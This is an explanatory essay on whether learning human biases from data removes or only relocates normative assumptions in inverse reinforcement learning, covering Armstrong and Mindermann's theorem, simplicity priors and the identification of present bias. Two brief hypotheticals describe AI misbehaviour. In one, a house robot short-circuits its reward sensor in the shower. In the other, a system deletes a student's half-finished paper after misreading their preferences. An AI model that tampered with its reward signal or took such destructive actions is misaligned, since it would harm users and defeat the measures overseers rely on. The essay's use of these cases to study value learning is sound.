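# Does learning human biases from data remove normative assumptions or only move them?

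## What does learning biases from data mean, and which assumptions is it meant to remove?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are records of someone's actions in a task, such as the route a driver took or the shops a walker passed before entering one. The output is a reward function, which represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state of the world or each action. AI safety researchers are interested in IRL because reward functions are hard to write by hand, and designers would not have to write one if a system could infer it.

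People make mistakes, though, and a record of their behaviour does not show which actions were mistakes. In most IRL methods, the designer handles this by building in an assumption about human error. "Bias learning" is the proposal to estimate people's characteristic mistakes from data, together with what they want. The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* discusses the same problem outside IRL, in the training of language models, where developers learn a reward function from human feedback, which can also contain mistakes.

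Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks, and still loses sleep over the deadline and misses it. The student fell for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. But an observer who assumes the student is rational has to conclude that the student prefers losing sleep over deadlines and missing them, which nobody would conclude about a friend.

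Knowing that people make mistakes doesn't help an observer much if the observer assumes the wrong mistake. Suppose the observer believes that the student overvalues the short term. Such a student would hardly give up sleep for the distant reward of a submitted paper, so the observer concludes that the student must have enjoyed the long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system reasoning this way would delete the half-finished paper so that the student could have the joy of writing it again.

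Both observers have the same record but disagree about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, biases included. In the paper's notation, π = D(w, r), where D is the planner, r is the reward function, and w is a model of the world (the possible states, the available actions, what each action leads to, and how far ahead the task runs). The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a candidate explanation of behaviour a planner-reward pair, meaning a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

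Demonstrations show only the policy. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) defines irrationality as the planner's deviation from a perfectly rational planner, and posits that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. If that is right, choosing the planner more or less determines the reward function as well, so what looks like a technical choice about noise determines what the system infers the person wants.

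### Three ways to handle mistakes

The oldest approach is to assume that people choose nearly optimally. The usual version is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s, future consequences included. The number α sets the level of noise. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows the person approaches perfect choice. (Shah and colleagues leave α out, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

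The formula handles random slips well because they point in no particular direction and average out as records accumulate. A systematic bias is a departure from the best action that recurs in a predictable direction, so it does not average out. With two options, the formula sets the ratio of their probabilities equal to exp(α × the difference in value). If a person smokes on nine days out of ten, α times the difference in value between smoking and abstaining is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2. For any positive α, this implies that the person values smoking more than abstaining, and another year of similar records would only make the estimate more precise.

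*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes the smoker as someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behavior very accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah explained that the true reward function would fit the behavior only if the person flipped a coin in that situation and it came up tails every time. Under the model, a hidden liking for the action is a far more likely explanation.

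By the time of that interview, Shah was close to defending Boltzmann rationality. He said a usable model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions above worse ones, and that the Boltzmann formula is a reasonable way of doing both. In a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, Paul Christiano grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another. He worries about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where people want a system that does better than the experts it learned from. A perfect predictor of experts only reproduces their behaviour, including their errors. A system could improve on them if it had a specification of which parts of their behaviour to throw out, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

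A more specific strategy is to name a bias in advance and fit its parameters to the person. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, the habit of making plans and later abandoning them. They modelled time inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so a larger k means a steeper discount. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55) but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 and 3.23). The person can therefore sincerely plan to wait for the larger sum and then take the smaller one when the day arrives. A sophisticated person foresees this change of mind and plans around it, while a naive person does not foresee it.

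The setting is a small grid of streets with places to eat. A naive walker who prefers the vegetarian cafe sets off along the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating there instead. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route around the donut shop. Each place gives some reward on arrival and some a step later, so the donut shop can be tempting at close range without being worth more overall.

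To infer what produced an observed walk, the program runs this model on combinations of preferences, beliefs, walker type (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated), discount rate k and noise level α. For each combination, it computes the probability of the observed walk and weights it by a prior, the probability assigned to that combination before seeing any data. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors between fixed bounds.

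In one test the walker ate at the donut shop in two episodes out of three and took the long way round to the cafe in the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that this walker prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the walker prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (plus or minus 7) of them also inferred a preference for the cafe. That range includes an even split, so the human judgments only weakly support the model's inference. The test does show that counting choices and inferring preferences can give opposite answers when the model allows for a bias.

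The weakness is that the designer chooses which bias to model. Fitting the model to data can change k, but no value of k turns discounting into the planning fallacy, so a designer who applied this model to the graduate student would conclude some version of "the student loves all-nighters". Misspecification is the specialist term for such a mismatch between the model of human choice and how people choose. Shah and colleagues think it is inevitable for any hand-picked bias because people are so complicated.

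Their third strategy is therefore to learn the planner itself. A neural network stands in for D, so the designer does not specify a discount curve or a list of errors. The network takes a world model and a reward function and outputs a policy, and training adjusts it until its policies match what people did. Shah and colleagues tried this approach on simulated people with a few familiar biases (time inconsistency, over- and underconfidence, short-sighted planning), but its main appeal is that it could learn biases nobody has thought to list. They concede that if designers already knew all the biases, building that knowledge in would be better.

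Bias learning is meant to remove two assumptions: that people choose optimally apart from random noise, and that the designer has picked the right bias and given it the right mathematical form. Shah and colleagues kept the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the designer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. They did not claim to remove every assumption, and they needed some like these because a planner that can be any function can reconcile any behaviour with any reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

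### Two things people mean by "normative assumption"

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations of behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits some of these assumptions but is misleading for others, because the definition covers two rather different kinds of assumption.

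The student's story seems to have an obvious moral only because it includes the fact that the student *expected the paper to take two weeks*, which was never in the behaviour. Without that fact, the story is about a person who started a month early, worked late and submitted nothing. Shah and colleagues ask how an observer could then tell a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Behaviour may not settle the matter, but the student did have an expectation, and may have mentioned it to a supervisor or written it in a calendar. An assumption about that expectation is normative only in the sense that behaviour cannot check it, though other evidence might.

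Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, a long-term smoker called Bob who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many circumstances, including hypothetical ones. They argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would miss his true values even with data from infinitely many of these hypothetical cases, and that people who judge what Bob values rely on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about.

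They rely partly on facts. An interviewer could find out whether Bob is in denial about the health effects, or believes he would relapse whatever he did. But suppose the interviewer has learned all the facts, and Bob turns out to have a strong craving and an equally sincere regret. Someone still has to decide which of the two counts as what Bob wants, and no further fact can settle that. The decision is a value judgement, so Hume's argument does apply to it. Christiano suspects that the answer from a mature cognitive science to what a person really wants might well be "Your question wasn't well defined."

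One natural answer runs the two kinds together. Shah, in an online comment, gave as an intuitive reason for calling his biases biases, and not part of his reward function, that he would be happy to get rid of them. Whether he would be happy to is a fact about him, and one can ask. That his being happy to settles the matter is a rule, and no answer he gives can confirm the rule. (It is an attractive rule. It is still one that somebody has to adopt.)

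### How to tell a removed assumption from a relocated one

Learning biases from data removes an assumption if the data could have shown it to be false, and only moves it if a different assumption would fit the behaviour equally well but yield a different reward function.

The restaurant example contains a case of each. A designer who fixed k at zero would have to treat the detour to the cafe as noise. Freeing k removes the assumption that people do not discount hyperbolically, because the detour can then count as evidence against zero, and a different set of walks could have counted as evidence for it. But when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of heavy noise, the probability that the walker prefers the cafe rose above 0.59, even though the three walks were the same and each explanation fitted them exactly as well as before. Some of the conclusion about the walker's tastes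 therefore came from a prior that the designers chose.

Two reward functions can be different and still describe the same wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the optimal behaviour. An assumption that picks between reward functions that differ only in this way does no harm. Problems arise when the candidates would have an assistant do different things, such as offering Bob a cigarette or keeping the packet out of sight.

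The result of the test also depends on the kind of data. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The student's expectation is not identifiable from keystrokes alone, but it may well be from keystrokes together with a calendar, so a designer who collects both can remove an assumption that a designer with only keystrokes can only move. Collecting other kinds of data does not remove value judgements. If the designers delete the line of code that treats smoking as a mistake, and instead train the planner on examples in which somebody has recorded the smoker's goal as good health, the judgement moves from the code to the recorded goal.

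## Why can behaviour alone not tell a bias from a preference?

In the simplest case, a person in a single state can work or rest, and always rests. At least three planner-reward pairs would produce this behaviour. The person may like rest and choose what they like best (a maximiser with a positive reward for rest), dislike rest and reliably choose what they like least (a minimiser with a negative reward for rest), or rest whatever their likes happen to be (an indifferent planner, whose output does not depend on the reward).

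Suppose a person can rest or work and prefers one to the other, which leaves two possible reward functions. A planner turns a reward function into an action, and only four planners are possible: choose the preferred action, choose the other action, always rest, or always work. That makes eight pairs of reward function and planner, and seeing the person rest rules out four. In two of the remaining pairs, the person prefers rest and either chooses the preferred action or always rests, and in the other two, the person prefers work and either chooses the less preferred action or always rests. An observer who began by treating all eight pairs as equally likely would still think the person equally likely to prefer rest or work, and seeing the person rest many more times would not rule out any more pairs.

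Nearly everyone would reasonably reject the minimiser explanation at once, but nothing in the record justifies rejecting it, because a minimiser who prefers work would leave exactly the same record.

### Every reward function fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version. They model a person who moves through a set of states, has a finite list of actions, and follows a policy π that picks one action in each state. A reward function R gives every state and action a value between −1 and 1. They assume the observer knows the environment and the whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in states that never come up. More observation therefore could not reduce any uncertainty that remains, because none of it comes from having a small sample.

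A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 then has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half only restates what "can produce" means. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it follows that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

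In statistical terms, the theorem shows up as a missing number. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

P(p) is the prior probability of each planner, and we cannot calculate the left-hand side without it. In the work and rest case, equal odds on the four planners gave even odds on the preference. An observer who puts 97% on the maximiser and 1% on each of the others will conclude from the same record that there is a 98% probability that the person prefers rest. Almost all of that confidence comes from the prior, which the observer held before the person did anything.

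### How badly an assistant could do

Not knowing what someone wants would matter less if an assistant could find a course of action that is tolerable under every reward function. The usual measure is regret. Write V*(s) for the most reward anyone could expect from state s onwards, and V^π(s) for what the assistant's policy π can expect, both under the same reward function R. Regret is the difference between them:

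Reg(π, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

For any policy the assistant might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function:

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work on faulty reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads maximum reward. The paper's proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world. If the true reward in a state is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mirror world has a true reward of 1 − r and a sensor fault that undoes the swap, so the robot receives identical signals in both. Over t steps, the robot's true rewards in the two worlds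 add up to t, so it cannot do well in both. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt the result by replacing the unknown sensor fault with the unknown planner.

The case of work and rest shows where the half comes from. Suppose an assistant books a day of rest with probability q and a day of work otherwise, and the person gets 1 for the preferred activity and 0 for the other. The regret is 1 − q if the person prefers rest and q if the person prefers work. One of these is always at least ½, which is half of the maximum regret of 1. The assistant minimises its worst-case regret by tossing a coin. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example in which either of two states might be the valuable one. No policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

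The bound covers only the worst case, and only when no reward function has been ruled out. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, since allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the signal and the true reward. A conference reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann saw little novelty in the regret theorem for the same reason, and advised them to emphasise the result about simplicity more.

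### More behaviour does not help

IRL researchers knew before 2017 that behaviour underdetermines reward, but the ambiguities they knew about are milder. One is the choice of scale, which is harmless. Another is called shaping. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which in the present notation (with γ as the discount per step and h as any function of the state) reads:

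R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that action a might lead to. The extra terms add h when the person arrives in a state and subtract it when they leave. Over an endless task, these terms cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so R and R′ lead to the same behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data from one environment can separate them.

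Behaviour in other environments can distinguish R from R′. If actions have different consequences, the deposits no longer cancel, and different actions become optimal under R and R′. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing *optimal* behaviour in a class of environments containing all possible dynamics resolves this kind of ambiguity.

The remedy works only because the observer knows that the behaviour is optimal. Without that knowledge, a new environment just adds states to the policy, and the indifferent planner can reproduce the longer policy as easily as the shorter one. Armstrong writes in *Reward learning summary* that once a system has learnt the person's policy, observing the person provides no further evidence.

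An observer could also assume, as Shah and colleagues did, that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That excludes some odd pairs of planner and reward function but leaves an important one possible. For any planner p, the negated planner −p flips the sign of a reward function and then plans as p would, so −p(R) = p(−R). Flipping the sign twice changes nothing, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If planner p with rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ explains a person's behaviour in three tasks, then −p with −R₁, −R₂ and −R₃ explains it equally well.

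Other kinds of data may distinguish a bias from a preference better than behaviour does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She holds a full house, a very strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls. This makes sense if she wants to win and is judging her chances by the cards, and equally if she wants to lose and is judging them by Bob's confidence. If someone could read the program in Alice's head, they might find a line that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, which would suggest that she wants money. If the line instead estimated that chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half, it would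 suggest that she wants to seduce him. But the reader could tell which line it was only by knowing what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain.

Knowing the whole program may not be enough either. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program is to press one button until an outside observer flips a switch, and then press another. We could say that the machine likes the first button and the switch coerces it, that it likes the second and the switch frees it from a constraint, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys.

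The same trouble appears in the data that companies use to train language models, where people compare two answers and pick one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the product of the person's attention and the difference in value. Suppose people choose answer A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. With no default tendency, A could be better by 1 with attention at 1, or better by 10 with attention at 0.1. A could also be worse by 1 with attention at 1, if people have a default of 2 in its favour, perhaps because it is longer or better formatted. Xing proves that, in general, these explanations cannot be separated by using a richer model, adding a prior or collecting more such comparisons. In a separate set of perceptual judgements, though, response times carried information about the size of the difference that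 single choices did not.

Intervening can also help identify a bias in some cases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concerns users who update honestly on experiences that a bias has distorted. Under one kind of fixed distortion, a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in another can never be told apart by their actions. For confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes, a period of interactions without reward makes the bias identifiable.

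### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are common in statistics and rarely worry anyone. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists draw the smooth one. In doing so they apply Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. An anti-rational person who wants the reverse of everything they do sounds contrived, so one might hope that a prior favouring simplicity would rule out such pairs.

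Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. In the usual version of the prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy π and that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- (p_π, 0): the planner always returns π, and the person wants nothing.
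- (p_g, R_π): the planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 for whatever the person does anyway and 0 for everything else.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the person loses 1 every time they do what they in fact do.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Under the second pair, the graduate student wanted to lose each hour of sleep and to miss the deadline. Under the third, the student hated everything they did, including eating lunch.

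All three degenerate pairs are very simple relative to the alternatives, because each can be built from the simplest compatible pair with little extra code. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three. If those lines take at most c bits, no degenerate pair is more than c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the negated pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so a person's reward function and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

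Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. The deductions are proofs, but they hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, because complexity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended account of human wants and biases is the single symbol 0 and every rival is enormously long. Translating between two languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the constructions above never add more than c bits, and reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

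The size of c matters. With c at 10 bits, the prior could still favour the intended pair over its negation by a factor of 1,024, and with c at 20 bits by about a million. The conference reviewer of the draft, which used a different proof, made a related complaint that if the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs count as among the simplest. The published definition still leaves the size of c to intuition. However, an equally reasonable programming language could reverse a difference of a few bits, so a designer who relied on that difference would be letting the choice of language determine whether the person is judged to like or hate their life.

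Occam's razor still fails if the measure of simplicity also counts running time. The first degenerate pair, (p_π, 0), takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two can be about as fast if planners may read the program that computes the reward. Without that access, the greedy planner would have to run the whole policy each time it checks an action. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude (p_π, 0), whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude (p_g, R_π). Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that uses one degenerate account in half the states and another in the rest might still pass.

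Machine learning engineers use regularisation, a family of techniques that penalise complicated models during training, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. In an editorial note to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah says the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, though he finds the proof suggestive.

### Is the sensible explanation complex?

The bad explanations are close to the simplest, but nothing so far shows how simple the good one is. If the explanation that people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes were itself the simplest, Occam's razor, applied strictly enough, might still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is not the simplest, but they call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

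Their main argument is that such a pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. The pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists. More generally, a planner-reward pair implies how much the person loses in each state by not acting optimally. For a real person these losses would vary in complicated ways, whereas for the degenerate pairs they are trivial, zero everywhere for the first two and 1 at every step for the third.

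They add that people disagree about what is rational, so any particular account of rationality reflects contingent choices. They also note that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method for a very long time without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

Armstrong later condensed the case in a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He argued that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, or even their full policy, so deducing them requires extra information, which normative assumptions supply. A commenter replied that behaviour also contains a lot of information, most of it unrelated to anyone's beliefs or preferences. The answer in the thread was that assuming people are fully rational and always do what they want explains all human behaviour, and is strictly simpler than any explanation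 that includes biases.

The argument is partly sound and partly doubtful. In the work and rest example, an observer who has seen the person rest needs exactly one more bit to know what the person prefers, and the record does not contain it. This restates Theorem 1. But it does not follow that the shortest program for the right pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. Any program that generates the policy, including the shortest, has features that the policy does not determine.

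### Would the argument defeat physics as well?

Daniel Kokotajlo used this gap in 2019 to object that the argument proves too much. He replaced the policy with the history of the universe, E, which physicists explain by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs exist here too, such as empty initial conditions with the single law "and then E happens", or initial conditions that already contain all of E with laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, for the same reason as before. The true laws and conditions are also complicated and contain information that E does not, and physicists have also searched for them for a long time without finishing. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics.

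Kokotajlo then stated the hypothesis that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann would have to refute this hypothesis, but everything they prove is consistent with it. If it is true, any short program for the policy already contains the person's real planner and real reward function, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they add something to that program. The intended pair can still be complex in absolute terms, because people are complex and the shortest program for their behaviour will be too.

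In the discussion that followed, Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. He defended the second half with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one. The second file has to be larger, unless the intricate picture is easy to derive from the first picture. The first picture stands for the policy, and the intricate one for the list of how biased the person is in every state. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it should prove, because under his hypothesis the list *is* easy to derive from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong conceded that this might be so, but said that the claim needs support and that the failure so far to find such a derivation is evidence against it. Kokotajlo has the stronger argument on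 this point. The conjecture may well be true, but it is unproven, and a long failure to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists.

The comparison with physics holds up less well. Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning the policy, whereas splitting the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also ask what *would* have happened. Under the law "and then E happens", the answer to every such question is E, which implies that publishing the nuclear launch codes would have been safe. This answers Armstrong only in part, because a policy already covers what the person would do in circumstances that never arise. Another participant identified a difference that matters more for bias learning. The laws of physics act on many different states, so the record contains many examples of input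 and output, whereas a planner acts on a reward function, and the record of one person contains only one output and not the input.

Kokotajlo argued that any theory has an inverted twin whose inversions cancel out, so if twins were a problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor works in other fields and that this one is therefore different, but that does not explain why. The difference is in how people use the theory. An engineer can build the same bridge with either of two theories that agree on every prediction. The pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) also agree on every prediction about the person, but an assistant that maximises −R does the worst thing it can by the standard of R. Kokotajlo's argument does not remove this problem, but an observer can remove it by assuming that people get what they want somewhat more often than chance would predict.

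That assumption looks so mild that a commenter on Armstrong's post did not think of it as an assumption. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the anti-rational account. It is enough only for someone who already believes that he did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that each bad explanation is easy to exclude, usually with about one bit, but that a great many others take its place, and that a designer who keeps excluding them ends up writing the right answer by hand. The commenter thought that a few ordinary constraints would remove large groups of bad explanations at once, but neither of them had a worked-out list of constraints to test.

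Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient after all. He expected that a mature theory of the brain would divide a person into many components rather than one planner and one reward function, and that people would then have to argue about which components an AI system should serve and which it should try to improve on.

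## Is a person who delays a task procrastinating or enjoying the free time?

Some ambiguity would remain even if a designer ruled out planners that reliably choose what a person likes least, along with the other contrived explanations. Suppose the unpleasantness of a task is 10 if a person does it today and 12 if they do it tomorrow, and the person puts it off. One explanation is present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present. If the person multiplies everything later than today by β = 0.7, tomorrow's unpleasantness counts as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than 10. But a person without present bias would also put the task off if tomorrow's unpleasantness really were 8.4, perhaps because today is sunny and rain is forecast for tomorrow.

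Both explanations are ordinary, but an assistant should treat the two people differently. Pushing the first person to start today leaves them better off by 2, if their long-run view is the one that counts. Pushing the second person leaves them worse off by 1.6. An assistant that puts probability p on present bias can therefore expect to gain 2p − 1.6(1 − p) by pushing, which is positive when p is above 0.44. Seeing the delay does not change p, because both people are certain to delay. An assistant that starts with p at 40% will therefore leave the person alone, while one that starts at 50% will push, even though both have the same evidence.

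Economists usually write present bias in a form called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is simpler than the hyperbolic curve that Evans and colleagues used for their walkers. At time t the person maximises

U(t) = u(t) + β · [δ · u(t+1) + δ² · u(t+2) + …]

Here u is the reward in each period, with costs counted as negative rewards. The long-run discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each period of delay. The present-bias factor β scales down all future rewards once, by the same proportion however long the delay. If β is 1, the person never changes a plan merely because time has passed.

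If β is below 1, the person may well change an earlier plan. On the day before the task becomes available, both dates lie in the future, so β applies to both costs. With β at 0.7 and δ at 1, the person compares 0.7 × 10 = 7 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and plans to do the task on the first day. When that day comes, β applies only to the later cost, so the person compares 10 with 8.4 and puts the task off.

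People can also be wrong about their own future bias. Let β̂ be the value of β that a person expects to have later. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person expects some bias but less than they will have.

### Waiting for an easier day

How inconvenient a task is also varies from day to day in ways nobody can fully predict, so even an unbiased person has a reason to wait. Someone with a tax return to file may wait for a quiet afternoon. Economists call the benefit of keeping that chance open the option value of waiting. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked whether an observer who sees only when people finish a task can distinguish this kind of waiting from delay caused by present bias.

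In their model, a person has T periods in which to do a task once, and suffers a known penalty if it is still undone at the end. Each period, the person sees the payoff from doing the task then, which can be positive or negative, and either does it or waits. The payoffs are drawn independently from a single distribution F, which the person knows but the observer doesn't. The observer knows the exact probability that the person finishes in each period, as if from unlimited data.

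Keeping F the same every day makes the observer's job easier. If F could change, the observer could explain any record by letting the task cost either 0 or 1 and setting each day's chance of a zero cost equal to that day's observed completion rate. This works for any β and δ, so the observer could learn nothing about either from the record.

The person does the task when today's payoff y beats the value of waiting, v(t). For a sophisticated person, with E for an average and P for a probability, that value is

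v(t) = βδ · E[y if y > v(t+1), otherwise 0] + δ · P(y ≤ v(t+1)) · v(t+1)

The first term covers the case where tomorrow is good enough and the person does the task then. The second covers the case where the person waits again, and has no separate β because v(t+1), the value of waiting as the person will see it tomorrow, already includes one.

As the deadline approaches, fewer draws remain, so the value of waiting never rises and the person becomes willing to do the task on worse days. Heidhues and Strack prove this for every β, every δ and every degree of naivete. Therefore, among people of one type who have not yet finished, the share who finish in each period never falls. The model predicts a last-minute rush for both biased and unbiased people. Some researchers had treated the rush as a sign of procrastination. Brown and Previtero, for instance, classified people who chose a health plan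 close to the deadline as procrastinators.

The main theorems show that even perfect knowledge of completion times rules out no value of β. For any sequence of completion probabilities that lies between 0 and 1 and never falls, and for any β and δ, some distribution F makes a sophisticated person with that β and δ produce exactly that sequence. The same holds for a fully naive person, provided δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty.

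A two-day case shows how a change in F can hide a change in β. Suppose the task must be done by the second day, δ is 1, and the person does it on the first day one time in three. A person with a β of 0.7 behaves this way if costs of 4, 7 and 13 are equally likely. The average cost is 8, so waiting counts as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and the person goes ahead only when the cost is 4. A person with a β of 1 behaves the same way if the equally likely costs are 4, 9 and 11, because the average is again 8 and only 4 is below it. When the first day's cost is the middle one, waiting raises the first person's expected cost by 1 (from 7 to 8) and lowers the second person's by 1 (from 9 to 8).

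The construction is harder for longer deadlines because all the days share one F. Adjusting F to match one day's completion probability also changes the value of waiting on other days. In the sophisticated case, Heidhues and Strack use a distribution with only a few possible payoffs and place most of them exactly at the person's values of waiting. The remaining unknowns then solve a set of linear equations.

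Data can still contradict the model. If a single person's chance of finishing fell as the deadline approached, no combination of β, δ and F would fit. (A mixed population can produce such a fall, because the keen people finish early and leave the others.) But if the model can fit a record at all, it can fit it equally well with every β. An observer who estimates β from completion times instead of assuming it has moved the assumption to the shape of F.

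### How much the assumed distribution decides

In practice, researchers assume a family of distributions for F and estimate its parameters along with β. Heidhues and Strack consider a parking fine due within thirty days, with a loss of 5 for not paying and δ = 1. One driver has β = 1 and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8. For both, the daily hassle of paying follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of bad days.

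On the last day, the unbiased driver pays if the hassle is below 5, and the biased driver pays only if it is below 0.8 × 5 = 4. If both faced the same distribution of hassle, the biased driver would pay less often. But if the biased driver's hassle is typically lower (a median of about 1.6, against 2.7 for the other) and more spread out, both drivers pay on the last day with a probability of about 73%, and their completion probabilities differ by less than 0.5% in each of the thirty periods. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider independently found the same problem in a simple model of how New Yorkers pay parking tickets.

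In that example the observer at least has the right family of distributions. Heidhues and Strack also work out what happens when the family is wrong and everything else is in the observer's favour. A person with β = 1 and δ = 1 has five periods to do a task, and the payoffs come from a uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely. The observer knows the completion probabilities exactly, knows the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and correctly takes δ to be 1. The only thing left to guess is the shape of the curve. These are the values of β that fit best, by squared distance:

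| Shape the observer assumes | β, if the observer assumes a naive person | β, if the observer assumes a sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the true shape) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All four wrong shapes make an unbiased person look like a procrastinator. The error is also hard to detect from the fit. The average log-likelihood, where higher is better, is −1.59186 for the true shape and −1.59187 for the normal curve. An observer who tried only the four wrong shapes and kept the best-fitting one would conclude that this person is naive with a β of about 0.82.

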